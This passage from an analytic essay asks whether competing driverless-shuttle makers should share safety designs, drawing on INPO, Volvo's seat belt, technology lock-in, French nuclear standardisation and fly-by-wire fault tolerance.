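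About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one visit. If they learned something useful to others, INPO posted it on a private website without naming the plant. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting.

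INPO also had ways of dealing with free riders. The operators' mutual insurer could see INPO's grades and charged badly run plants more, and an operator that left INPO risked losing its insurance. In the 1980s, inspectors found serious safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some workers were sleeping on the job. After the federal regulator shut the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

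Rees's 1994 book on the industry after the accident, *Hostages of Each Other*, explains in its title why competitors would accept this. Industry officials told him that before 1979 each operator had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, they united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". An accident at one reactor might turn the public and the government against all of them, which in the model is a very large L.

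The operators also had little to lose by sharing. They were regulated utilities, used a small number of known designs, and could seldom take one another's customers. But all this had been true before the accident, when they kept to themselves, so a small r was evidently not enough. Three Mile Island seems to have changed their estimate of L. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, explains the change more specifically, saying that federal nuclear liability law had made the operators insurers of one another and that the accident made them realize this.

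Since the 1980s, American nuclear plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and have exposed their workers to much less radiation. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises the added regulation and stronger enforcement after the accident. INPO is better evidence that firms will share their failures under the right conditions than of how many accidents such sharing prevents. It also kept its grades from the public, which made it easier for operators to be candid but harder for outsiders to check whether the inspectors were strict enough.

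Oil companies met those conditions less fully. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the oil-spill commission that "safety is not proprietary". But he pointed out that his industry kept moving to new places and adopting new technologies, and the government's offshore regulator warned that inspectors from one company might see another's confidential technology. The *Oil & Gas Journal* added that antitrust concerns weigh more on oil executives than on regulated utilities. Driverless-car makers resemble the oil companies. Their designs differ, they compete for the same passengers, and a lesson about safety may help a rival enter a city.

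### What Volvo gave away

Musa and Khawaja cite the three-point seat belt as proof that a company can give away a safety method and benefit everyone. They write that Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin introduced the belt in 1959, Volvo opened the patent to all carmakers, and universal adoption followed. Other accounts suggest that Volvo gave up less than this implies and that adoption took much longer.

Bohlin applied for a Swedish patent on his three-point seat belt in August 1958. It was not the first such belt, and according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the patent office was unsure whether it was new enough to protect. According to Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962*, the American patent came only in 1962, and Volvo sought no royalties from other makers who used the design. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates the decision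 to make the design free to use to around 1963, when Volvo was already fitting front belts in all its cars.

By letting other carmakers use its seat belt patent, Volvo gave up possible royalties and the chance to keep a good belt to itself, at least until somebody challenged the patent or designed around it. It could not have kept the idea secret, because anyone could see how the belt worked by sitting in the car. A robotaxi company that shares its test data, however, gives away something its rivals could not learn by riding in its vehicles.

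The model wrongly predicts that Volvo would keep the belt to itself, since nobody blamed Volvo for deaths in other makers' cars and L was therefore close to zero. Volvo may have wanted to save lives. It may also have gained more from the credit than it would have earned from exclusivity, since it was building its brand on safety, in which case r was negative. The model leaves out this reason to share, which applies to any firm whose customers notice and reward generosity.

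The belt spread at very different speeds in Sweden and Germany. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an account by the German patent office (DPMA), says that more than three-quarters of new Swedish cars had safety belts by 1961, though not necessarily of Bohlin's type. German law required belts in new cars only from January 1974, more than 15 years after Bohlin applied for his patent. Drivers had to wear them from 1976, but only about 60 per cent did until August 1984, when the government introduced a fine of 40 marks. The rate then rose to over 90 per cent.

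In the United States, Volvo's evidence may have mattered as much as its patent. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents and claimed that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by up to 75 per cent. Lemelson-MIT says the study helped inspire the American rule requiring three-point belts in front seats, and helped persuade other governments to follow. Although any carmaker was free to fit the belt, it took legislation in Germany and the United States to make it universal in cars.

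### When a leader wants others to copy it

Some leading firms would like everyone to use their method, because rivals would find it expensive. Salop and Scheffman (1983) set out the economics of this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a working paper for the FTC. A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs, and therefore the market price, by more.

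Suppose the leading shuttle maker persuades regulators to require a monitor with its own laser scanner, which the leader's shuttles already have. The rule costs the leader $1,000 per shuttle in extra paperwork and its rivals $10,000 in new equipment. If the price of a shuttle then rises by $6,000, the leader earns $5,000 more on each one it sells. Its total profit rises unless the higher price drives away too many customers.

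*Anticompetitive Overbuying* (Salop, 2006) explains why raising rivals' costs is a greater worry for competition law than predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to drive others out. The firm need not force its rivals out of business or lose money in the meantime, and customers do not get even a brief period of low prices. The rivals may not complain much, because the higher price can make up for some or all of their extra cost.

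Such a leader would publish its requirements but keep the know-how that makes them cheap to meet. Waymo's 2023 account of its safety cases, which describes the method but omits the evidence, would fit this strategy, but it would equally fit a wish to help others without giving away data. Waymo's recent support for government regulation is similarly ambiguous. *Issues in Science and Technology* attributes it to a concern for public trust, which robotaxi companies need in order to expand, but a company with most of the market can also afford regulation more easily than a newcomer.

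A rule can be good even if the motive behind it is self-interested. If the compulsory monitor prevents enough deaths, the public may be better off even at $6,000 more per shuttle. But officials should ask whether a cheaper design could prevent as many deaths, and they should not rely on the leader for the answer.

### The yardstick of negligence

Firms may also worry that a common safety case would be used against them in court. Someone who sues a shuttle maker for negligence has to show that it took less care than a reasonable maker would have. The injured person's lawyers need experts to say what reasonable care involves when every firm works in its own way, but if the industry has a common safety case, the lawyers can ask why this maker skipped a step that its competitors accepted. Firms that lag behind the rest therefore have a strong reason not to want one.

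Following the common safety case would strengthen a firm's legal defence but not guarantee its success. American lawyers learn this from *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts ultimately decide what care requires.

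So shuttle makers could not protect themselves by jointly adopting an undemanding safety case. A court could find that the whole industry should have done better, particularly if a cheap and effective monitor was already on sale. But Hand was writing about available devices, and a method that one firm keeps secret is not available to the others. If the leader publishes its method, rivals will find it harder to explain to a jury why they did without it. The leader will also find it harder to explain its own lapses, because an injured person's lawyers can quote the document against it.

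## Whether a common design slows innovation

A shuttle maker may refuse a common safety case even if it has no secrets to protect and no fear of lawsuits, because nobody yet knows which shuttle design is best. If rivals agree on a design now, engineers may stop looking for a better one. Industries tend to settle on one design, and innovation changes when they do. But many settle without any agreement, so the fair comparison for an agreed design is the one the market would have reached by itself, not endless variety.

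In 1978, William Abernathy and James Utterback described how a product usually develops. While it is new, firms sell very different versions of it and change them often. According to Clark's *Interaction of design hierarchies* (1985), performance criteria are still vague in this "fluid" period. Factories need flexible equipment and a lot of labour because the product keeps changing. Then one combination of features, which Abernathy and Utterback called the dominant design, wins so many buyers that other firms copy it. Firms now compete more on price, so engineers turn from inventing new versions to finding cheaper ways of making the accepted one. They install specialised machinery, which eventually makes any large change to the product expensive.

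Ford's Model T shows how building around one design can lower prices but make change harder. Its price fell from about $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the 1920s, largely because Ford built its factories around one car. When buyers began to prefer more comfortable cars, Ford had to stop production for months in 1927 to switch to the Model A.

A shift from product to process innovation would have some benefit for a braking monitor, since more engineers would work on the faults of a known device. The sequence also does not prove that convergence slows innovation, because engineers may converge when they have already found most of the good ideas. Aircraft makers also settled on similar designs, and they kept improving them for decades. The objection therefore needs evidence that an industry can settle on a bad design and keep using it.

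### How a market can pick the worse design

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how this could happen even if every buyer chooses sensibly. In his model, two designs compete, and each improves as more buyers adopt it, because makers learn from its use. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Each takes whichever design is worth more to it at that moment and keeps it.

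Suppose the designs are a laser-based monitor and a radar-based one, and half the buyers are dry towns and half are foggy towns. A dry town values the laser at $10,000 and the radar at $7,500. A foggy town values the laser at $5,500 and the radar at $10,000. Each sale of a design raises that design's value by $1,000 for every later buyer.

At first each town buys the monitor that suits its weather. But if the laser gets five sales ahead, foggy towns switch to it as well. If seven of the first nine buyers happen to be dry towns, for example, the next foggy town can choose between a laser monitor worth $12,500 and a radar monitor worth $12,000. It buys the laser, and so does every town after it. If the radar gets three sales ahead instead, dry towns switch to radar and nobody buys the laser any more.

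Until one of these things happens, the laser's lead is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so its average over many runs stays at zero. If p is the chance that the laser wins, then

5p − 3(1 − p) = 0,

which makes p three in eight. Yet the radar is the better choice for the towns as a whole, since its starting value averages $8,750 against $7,750 for the laser. The worse design wins more than a third of the time.

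A subsidy of $2,000 on every radar monitor from the start would cut the laser's chance of winning from three in eight to one in eight. This is because dry towns would switch to radar once it led by one sale, while foggy towns would stay with radar until the laser led by seven. Once the laser is 20 sales ahead, the same subsidy has no effect. Bringing back a foggy town would then take a subsidy of more than $15,500, and the figure rises with each sale. Economists call this persistence lock-in.

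An industry agreement works much like an early subsidy. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that buyers who try to predict which technology others will choose can make lock-in more likely. If five large shuttle makers announce that they favour the laser, even a foggy town may buy one before any technology has a lead. The announcement does harm if the makers chose badly, but it can also prevent lock-in to a worse technology that early buyers happened to choose.

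The strength of lock-in depends on why a popular design is worth more. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains from using the same gauge as its neighbours because trains can then run across both networks. A shuttle with a radar monitor, by contrast, can share the road with a laser-equipped one, so its maker gains from its design's popularity mainly through cheaper parts, shared experience and assessors who already know what to look for. Those gains may stop growing, and Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the improvements from use level off.

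### The typewriter keyboard as a test

It is hard to find out whether real industries have locked in a worse design, because the rejected design rarely gets as much development as the one adopted. Arthur suspected that steam cars might have matched petrol cars with equal development, but this can't be tested. Keyboards are easier to compare, because the alternatives still exist and researchers can time people using them.

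The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known case in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The paper traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his machine between 1867 and 1873 because its type bars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Remington made the machine, but at the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and rivals soon offered machines without type bars. Even so, by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY.

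David attributes this to three conditions. A typewriter is worth more if typists know its keyboard, so the machine and the skill have to match. The more common a keyboard is, the cheaper it becomes to use, because employers can find trained staff and typists can find work. And a typist who has learned one layout cannot easily unlearn it, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

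He cited the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, which places the most common letters under the strongest fingers, as evidence that QWERTY was the wrong layout. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had supposedly shown that retraining a group of typists on Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and they criticized the Navy study in particular.

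*Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) retold the story of QWERTY and Dvorak for general readers. In the Navy's experiment, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 who had extra training on QWERTY gained only 28 per cent. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies at the time, and a later researcher reported that he had run the experiment himself.

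That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the federal government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who kept practising on QWERTY. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. At that rate a typist would need about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time typing, to recover the time spent on training. The same practice might also have made the typists faster on QWERTY.

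David argued that employers ignored such a good investment because a typist trained at one firm's expense might leave for another. This would be a good explanation if the training took two years to pay for itself, but it is less convincing if it took only ten days, since few typists leave that quickly.

The original layout was also deliberate. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay worked out which pairs of letters had neighbouring type bars on an 1896 Remington, and so were liable to jam, and counted how often those pairs occur in *A Tale of Two Cities*. QWERTY produced 158 such pairs, or about one in every 860 words. Dvorak's layout would have produced 5,099, or one in every 27 words, and an alphabetical keyboard 9,649. QWERTY was therefore very good at preventing jams, but later machines did not have that problem.

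The keyboard therefore shows that a design can outlive its purpose, but not that this does much harm. The evidence allows for a Dvorak advantage of a few per cent at most, which hardly justifies switching. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude more generally that entrepreneurs will overcome a bad standard if the alternative is good enough. That is less reassuring for safety, because the person harmed by a bad design may have no way to get it replaced. A slow typist wastes her own time or her employer's, so one of them has a reason to pay for something better, but a pedestrian in front of a shuttle did not choose its monitor and cannot pay the operator to replace it.

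### Ten designs or one

Even when a common design is good, every copy shares its faults. Suppose ten firms each design their own monitor, and each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. On average, 0.1 of the ten firms will have a flawed monitor. The chance that at least one firm does is about 9.6 per cent, and the chance that all ten do is one in 100 billion billion.

Now suppose the ten firms pool their engineers and produce one monitor, which they check so well that its chance of a fatal flaw is only 0.2 per cent. The expected number of firms with a flawed monitor falls to 0.02. But all ten firms now share any flaw, so the chance that all of them have a flawed monitor rises from practically nothing to 0.2 per cent.

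Whether separate designs or a common one is better depends on how much extra harm results when all ten firms fail at once rather than at different times. Call this extra harm K, and let h be the harm from one firm's failure. The expected harm is 0.1h with separate designs and 0.02h + 0.002K with a common one, so the common design is better if K is less than 40h.

K is probably small for a shuttle to a hospital, because patients will take taxis if every shuttle in the country stops. K may be enormous if driverless vehicles have replaced the taxis, buses and ambulances. It would also be large if the flaw could injure people in every city before anyone noticed.

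The calculation makes separate designs look better than they are, because real firms' failures are not independent. If a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a mistake that all ten make, complete failure has a probability of about 0.1 per cent, and the common design is preferable until K reaches 80h. But the argument for a common design depends on its being better checked. If each firm assumes that the other nine have done the checking, the chance of a flaw may stay at 1 per cent, and the common design then has no advantage.

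Firms could also settle on a number of designs between one and ten. Suppose two groups of five firms each develop a monitor, and each monitor has a 0.4 per cent chance of a flaw because fewer engineers check it than would check a single shared design. The expected number of firms with a flawed monitor is 0.04, twice as many as with a single design, but the chance that all ten firms have one is only about one in 62,500. On these numbers, two designs do better than one whenever K is more than about 10h, and better than ten unless K is thousands of times h. All the rates are invented, but a small number of well-checked designs will often do better than either a single design or one for each firm.

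Firms also find faults sooner in a common design. If a fault occurs once in a million hours and each firm's fleet runs for 100,000 hours a year, a firm working alone will wait ten years on average to see it. Ten firms using the same monitor will together see it in about a year. They can then all repair it after one accident, if the firm that had the accident tells the others.

### How light water came to dominate nuclear power

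Nuclear reactors are a harder test than keyboards because they are expensive, dangerous and slow to replace. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Engineers in the 1950s had other options. Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons, and Canada developed a type that uses heavy water.

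Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water reactors became dominant largely because the US Navy had adopted them early for submarines and developed them intensively. Submarines need compact reactors, but compactness matters much less in a power station. Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team adapted a ship's reactor for the first American civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which was running less than four years after work began on the site, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*. By the time the alternatives were ready for the market, light water reactors were well ahead.

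American manufacturers then widened the lead by selling complete plants at fixed prices. They lost heavily on these sales, but the low prices encouraged other utilities to order similar plants without a price guarantee. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) finds that utilities had ordered most of the existing American plants before anyone knew what the earliest commercial ones actually cost to build and run. As a result, the manufacturers' competing designs were never properly compared. This is close to Arthur's model, with the Navy as the early buyer whose needs differed from everyone else's.

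It is less certain that light water was also the worse technology. Cowan reports that it is "considered inferior" to others, but the countries that backed gas cooling had trouble with it. Work on Britain's gas-cooled Dungeness B station began in 1965, and it first supplied electricity in 1983. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design around 1970 for a light-water design under an American licence, and Britain later built a light-water plant at Sizewell. Both countries probably turned to light water partly because their engineers thought it was the better design and partly because others already had experience with it.

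The industry settled on one type of reactor without any agreement among rivals and before it had evidence about costs. A single large customer and a few loss-making sales were enough to bring this about. If shuttle makers refuse to agree on a monitor, the first airport to order 500 shuttles may choose one for them.

### France's series and America's variety

France and the United States both chose light-water reactors but then organised their construction differently. The French state utility, EDF, ordered pressurised-water reactors in large series from one manufacturer and acted as its own architect-engineer, the firm that designs the whole plant and manages its construction. It built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts, 20 of about 1,300 and four of about 1,450. American utilities bought from four reactor manufacturers and hired various engineering firms, which often adapted the plant to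 the customer and the site. American operators shared lessons through the institute they founded after Three Mile Island, but because their plants differed, they could seldom copy one another's repairs exactly.

In a 2010 study of the French programme, Arnulf Grubler estimated that the real construction cost per kilowatt roughly tripled between the first reactors and the last, although one would expect it to fall. He worked backwards from EDF's yearly investment because the company had not published the cost of each plant. In 2012 France's national audit office released figures that show a smaller rise. In 2010 prices, they run from about €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, the first plant of the series, to about €2,060 at Chooz B, the first with 1,450-megawatt reactors. Civaux, the second plant of that type, cost about €1,370 per kilowatt.

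Costs rose when EDF moved to a new model and fell by about a third when it built that model again. Two plants are weak evidence, but Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel found a similar pattern in a 2015 statistical study of construction costs in France and the United States. They looked for two effects of standardisation. First, a country building only a few models at once may finish them faster, because suppliers and inspectors repeat the same work. Second, a builder that has already completed a model may build it again more cheaply.

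They found both effects, but experience with a model reduced costs only when the same architect-engineer built it again. A firm that built a model another firm had already completed saved no significant amount. This suggests that shuttle makers would gain less from sharing a design than from sharing the team that builds it. Five firms that each build their own monitor from a reference architecture may save much less than EDF did by repeating its own designs.

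Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also found that innovation, measured by patents, made reactors more expensive to build, whereas it makes most energy technologies cheaper. Some of the extra money bought safer or more efficient reactors, so the innovation was not necessarily a mistake. But buyers have to weigh such improvements against the lower cost of a standard design. A firm may be right that a common design would hold back improvements, and a utility could still have good reason to prefer the cheaper plant.

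### The cracks of 2021

In late 2021, EDF's inspectors found cracks at Civaux in pipes that inject cooling water into the reactor in an emergency. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension slowly cracks in a corrosive environment. Chooz B had the same design, so EDF shut down the reactors at both plants, its four largest. It then found similar cracks at Penly, which has 1,300-megawatt reactors. During 2022, EDF had about a dozen reactors out of service at once for inspection or repair.

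French nuclear output fell by more than a fifth that year, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over four decades. The cracks were one reason, and another was that EDF was catching up on maintenance delayed by the pandemic. The drop came when Europe was already short of Russian gas. Nobody was hurt. The harm came from losing many reactors at once, which is the K in the calculation above. A country with 56 unrelated reactors would have lost fewer at a time, though it might also have taken longer to recognise a crack in one as a warning about the others.

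However, the cracking did not affect the whole fleet equally. The 16 reactors most prone to it were the four largest and 12 of the 1,300-megawatt units, and the 900-megawatt reactors were hardly affected. The shape of the pipes seems to have mattered most, and the later series had a different layout. Changing the design every decade or so had raised France's construction costs, but it also kept more than half of its reactors largely free of cracks.

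### One assessment for several regulators

A manufacturer that sells one reactor design abroad has to defend it separately to each country's regulator, and each may require changes. EDF said in 2024 that British rules had required some 7,000 changes to the reactor it was building at Hinkley Point C, although it had already built the type elsewhere. Such changes use up much of the saving expected from a standard design.

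Regulators have tried to reduce the repetition. In 2006 several began comparing their reviews of new reactors through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme. The American and Canadian regulators agreed in 2019 to work together on advanced reactors and later reviewed parts of the same small boiling-water design. The French, Finnish and Czech regulators started a joint early review of EDF's small reactor, Nuward, in 2022. In September 2025 the British and American governments announced that their regulators would make more use of each other's assessments. In all these arrangements each country still makes its own final decision.

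A shared assessment can help a newcomer as much as an established design. Suppose a review costs $50 million in each of five countries. A firm with a new reactor must find $250 million before it can sell in all five, and many good designs will never raise that much. If the regulators accept one thorough review for $80 million, the newcomer needs less than a third of the money. But a single mistaken reviewer would then keep a sound design out of all five countries, or let an unsound one in. An early joint review need not freeze a design, either. Nuward had one, and EDF still dropped its original plans in 2024 in favour of more proven technology.

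### How far the objection reaches

The levels of sharing can be sorted by what a shuttle maker would have to do to try something different. If the industry shares only a vocabulary, the maker has to do nothing extra, and agreed terms may even help it explain why a new kind of monitor causes fewer near misses.

An agreed acceptance criterion is almost as harmless if it states how many deaths or injuries are tolerable and leaves the means open. It can even encourage innovation, because inventors then know what a new design has to achieve. It restricts design only when it prescribes equipment instead of a result. Shared incident reports do not restrict design either, and they give every firm better evidence about which ideas work. American utilities lacked that evidence when they ordered their reactors in the 1960s.

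Argument templates fall in between. Their upper levels suit almost any machine, but a maker whose design does not fit the lower ones has to write its own branch of the argument and persuade an assessor who has seen the standard branch 50 times. That takes time and money, but the maker can still do it if the template is optional and allows alternatives. The objection is therefore weak against the upper levels and moderately strong against the lower ones.

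The objection is stronger against a shared safety concept, because the concept rules out some designs, but it still leaves much to invent. Once makers accept that a simple computer should check a complicated one, they can compete to build a checker that reacts faster, brakes more gently or sees through fog. The main risk is choosing a concept before anyone has operating experience. The nuclear industry chose too early in this way, and Steiner's forum ran the same risk. David later argued in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that public policy can help by keeping options open until people know more about the consequences of a choice. Shuttle makers could do the same by publishing a concept without requiring it, and by letting it lapse after, say, five years unless the accident record supports it.

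The objection is strongest against a shared component. A maker that wants a different monitor must give up the common part, its price and its test record, and the supplier has little reason to replace a product that everyone already buys. A single fault can also stop every fleet. The saving may still justify sharing a simple, well-understood part whose failure would do limited harm. For a monitor that thousands of lives depend on, makers would do better to keep at least two independent designs in service, even if each costs more to check.

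## How aircraft makers came to similar designs

Aircraft are the usual example of rivals who ended up with common designs without agreeing on them. According to Air & Space Magazine's *How the 747 Got Its Hump*, most large jets look like members of one family, "even those designed by arch-rivals". Their engines hang on pylons below and ahead of swept-back wings, and the main landing gear folds from the same place behind the rear wing spar. Competition made designs similar mainly in the airframe, where designers could see quickly which ideas were better. Governments did much more to shape the computers that now fly the aircraft, and the makers still build those computers differently. This weakens an argument that a firm might make for refusing to negotiate a common safety case, which is that competition will produce one in time, as it did with aircraft.

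### From biplanes to metal monoplanes

In the 1920s, most aircraft were still biplanes made of wood, fabric and wire. The two wings and the struts between them formed a light, stiff frame, but the struts and wires caused a lot of drag. A monoplane with a thicker wing could carry its loads inside the wing, and a metal skin could bear part of those loads. Hugo Junkers flew an all-metal monoplane in Germany in 1915, but such aircraft did not dominate air transport until the mid-1930s. By then the Boeing 247 and the Douglas DC-3 had the same basic layout, with two engines, a low metal wing and retractable wheels.

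An accident and an airline's difficulty buying planes both helped bring aircraft makers to similar designs. In 1931 a Fokker airliner with a wooden wing broke up over Kansas, killing all eight people aboard, including the football coach Knute Rockne. The government then demanded inspections that made wooden airliners expensive to run. TWA, which had operated the Fokker, could not get Boeing 247s quickly because Boeing had promised the first 60 to a sister airline. In 1932 TWA asked other makers for a metal aircraft, and Douglas responded with the DC-1, which it developed into the DC-3.

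The fact that aircraft makers settled on metal does not prove that wood was worse. The historian Eric Schatzberg has argued that American engineers favoured metal partly because they associated it with progress, and that they put far less effort into improving wood. Britain's wooden Mosquito was one of the fastest aircraft of the Second World War.

### Northrop's fixed wheels

The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti studied one part of this change, retractable landing gear, in a 1994 article. Folding the wheels away reduces drag, but the mechanism adds weight and cost, and it can jam. In the early 1930s, makers tried wheels that folded backwards, sideways into the wing or up into the fuselage, and some that folded only halfway. John Northrop, a leading American designer, kept the wheels of his fast monoplanes fixed and enclosed them in streamlined fairings called trousers.

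Northrop's choice looks backward only in hindsight. The drag of a fixed wheel grows with the square of the aircraft's speed, and the engine power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. Suppose ordinary fixed gear absorbs 25 horsepower at 150 miles an hour, and the weight and upkeep of a folding mechanism cost the operator as much as 60 horsepower would. Folding wheels are then worthwhile at any speed v, in miles an hour, for which

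25 × (v/150)³ > 60,

which means above about 200 miles an hour. If trousers halve the drag of the fixed gear, the threshold rises to about 250. The horsepower figures are invented, but the result is close to the rule that designers eventually adopted. According to Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty*, which discusses Vincenti's study, they concluded that aircraft should have retractable gear at speeds above 200 to 250 miles an hour. Northrop's Alpha of 1930 was slower than that, so fixed wheels suited it well. Engines then became more powerful, and in 1936 Northrop's company gave its A-17 attack aircraft folding wheels.

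Aircraft makers took about a decade to eliminate the other arrangements. The Boston Fed attributes the outcome to a consensus among designers who understood the trade-offs between speed, cost and maintenance. Some of the technology was adopted late. Niels Christensen, an independent inventor, patented the rubber O-ring in 1937, but manufacturers ignored it until the wartime build-up, when the military tested it on a Northrop aircraft and found that it stopped leaks in retractable landing gear.

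This process worked because there were many makers, a new prototype was fairly cheap, and a test flight soon showed whether folding wheels made an aircraft faster. Nobody can compare the safety of flight computers that way. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies three million hours a year in total. If its computers fail catastrophically once in a billion hours, the fleet will have, on average, one such accident about every 330 years. Computers ten times worse would cause one about every 33 years. An airline would probably never notice the difference, so it could not learn from experience which computer was safer.

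### One failure in a billion hours

In the 1970s, NASA wanted airliners that burned less fuel. One way was to make the aircraft less stable, which allowed a smaller tail and so reduced weight and drag. But computers would have to make constant corrections to keep the aircraft under control. Engineers call such a system fly-by-wire because electrical signals replace the cables and rods between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail.

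Lala, Landwehr and Meyer (2020), in *Communications of the ACM*, describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how reliable flight controls should be. It first proposed that they should be as reliable as the wings, which meant they should never fail. Engineers could not design to that requirement, so in May 1974 the FAA sent NASA a one-page memo. It explained that any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable", and that it had accepted analyses that predicted a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

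According to official guidance on the rule, the number is based on past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused around a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. An aircraft was assumed, as a guess, to have 100 different failures that could each destroy it. To keep them from causing more accidents than that in total, each was limited to one in a billion hours.

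Manufacturers could choose their own designs, but they could not meet the target by relying on a single computer, because every computer of the time fell far short of it.

### What SIFT and FTMP established

NASA paid for two competing designs. SRI International, a research institute in California, designed SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), and the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts designed FTMP (Fault-Tolerant Multi-Processor). Bendix and Collins, two avionics companies, built the machines.

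*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes SRI's design. Several processors run the same task, and each stores its result in its own memory. A processor that needs the result reads the copies over separate connections and takes the majority value. Processors can read one another's memories but cannot write to them. This provides what engineers call fault containment: a faulty processor can supply bad data but cannot damage another processor's data.

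The published failure rates show why voting alone was not enough. Wensley and colleagues expected a main processor to fail about once in 10,000 hours, which gives it a 0.1 per cent chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Three voting processors lose their majority if two fail, and the chance of that is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million, per flight. This is 300 times the target, which allows only one in 100 million.

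SIFT therefore also removes a faulty processor from service and gives its work to the others. With five processors, it runs out of spares only if four fail, which would happen on about five flights in a trillion. The greater danger is that a second processor fails while the system is still working around the first, which SRI's engineers pessimistically assumed would always cause a crash. If λ is the hourly failure rate of one processor and τ is the time needed to work around a failure, in hours, the chance of such a double failure is about

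5λ × 4λτ = 20λ²τ

per hour. With λ at one in 10,000, this stays below one in a billion only if τ is less than 0.005 hours, or 18 seconds. No crew could diagnose a faulty processor and reassign its work that quickly, so the computers had to do it automatically.

The project's most influential result came from the problem of keeping the processors' clocks in step. Usually, each of three clocks read the other two and set itself to the middle of the three values. Suppose clock A is at 10 microseconds and clock B is at 20, while clock C is faulty and sends 5 to A and 25 to B. A has the values 5, 10 and 20, so it keeps its own time. B has 10, 20 and 25, so it does the same. The two good clocks never correct each other, and they drift apart until the system fails.

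The SRI team proved that no method can protect three clocks against a fault like this. Four clocks can tolerate one faulty clock if they also share their readings of one another. In general, a system needs more than three times as many clocks as the faults it has to tolerate. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

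Such behaviour does occur in real machines. According to a summary by RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, a 2003 paper by Kevin Driscoll and colleagues describes a series of Byzantine faults in a major fly-by-wire airliner type. The incidents almost led to the type being grounded.

The FTMP and SIFT projects agreed on the principles but differed on nearly everything else. FTMP grouped its processors and memories in threes that worked in close step, and it used special circuits for the voting that SIFT did in software. NASA later found that the software voting took up a lot of SIFT's processor time. Draper's engineers injected faults into FTMP's hardware, measured how the machine responded, and used the measurements in a mathematical model of its reliability.

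According to Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, this work corrected an assumption many designers held in the 1970s, that duplicating a computer made a system tolerant of faults. It was easy to build a redundant system that failed more often than a single computer. By 1994, when they wrote, the theory had dealt so well with independent hardware faults that common-mode failures had become the main danger. Voting is useless against these failures because all the computers can produce the same wrong answer.

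### The A320 and the 777

One defence is diversity within the system, which aircraft engineers call dissimilarity. Airbus and Boeing both adopted it, but in different ways.

Airbus moved to full fly-by-wire in stages. Traverse's *Airbus Electrical Flight Controls* traces the system back to Concorde, which had analogue electrical controls with a mechanical back-up. In the early 1980s, the A310 used digital computers for its slats, flaps and spoilers. The A320, certified in 1988, was the first airliner to use digital computers for its main flight controls.

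The A320 has seven flight control computers, five of which control most of the movement of the control surfaces. Each of the five has a command half and a monitor half. Both calculate where a surface should go, and the monitor compares the results. If they differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Disconnecting is the safe response because a disagreement does not show which half is wrong. The aircraft therefore needs several such computers to be sure of keeping one. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris separately require that the system send out no erroneous signals and that it remain available. The five computers are of two types with different processors, and the two halves of each run different software.

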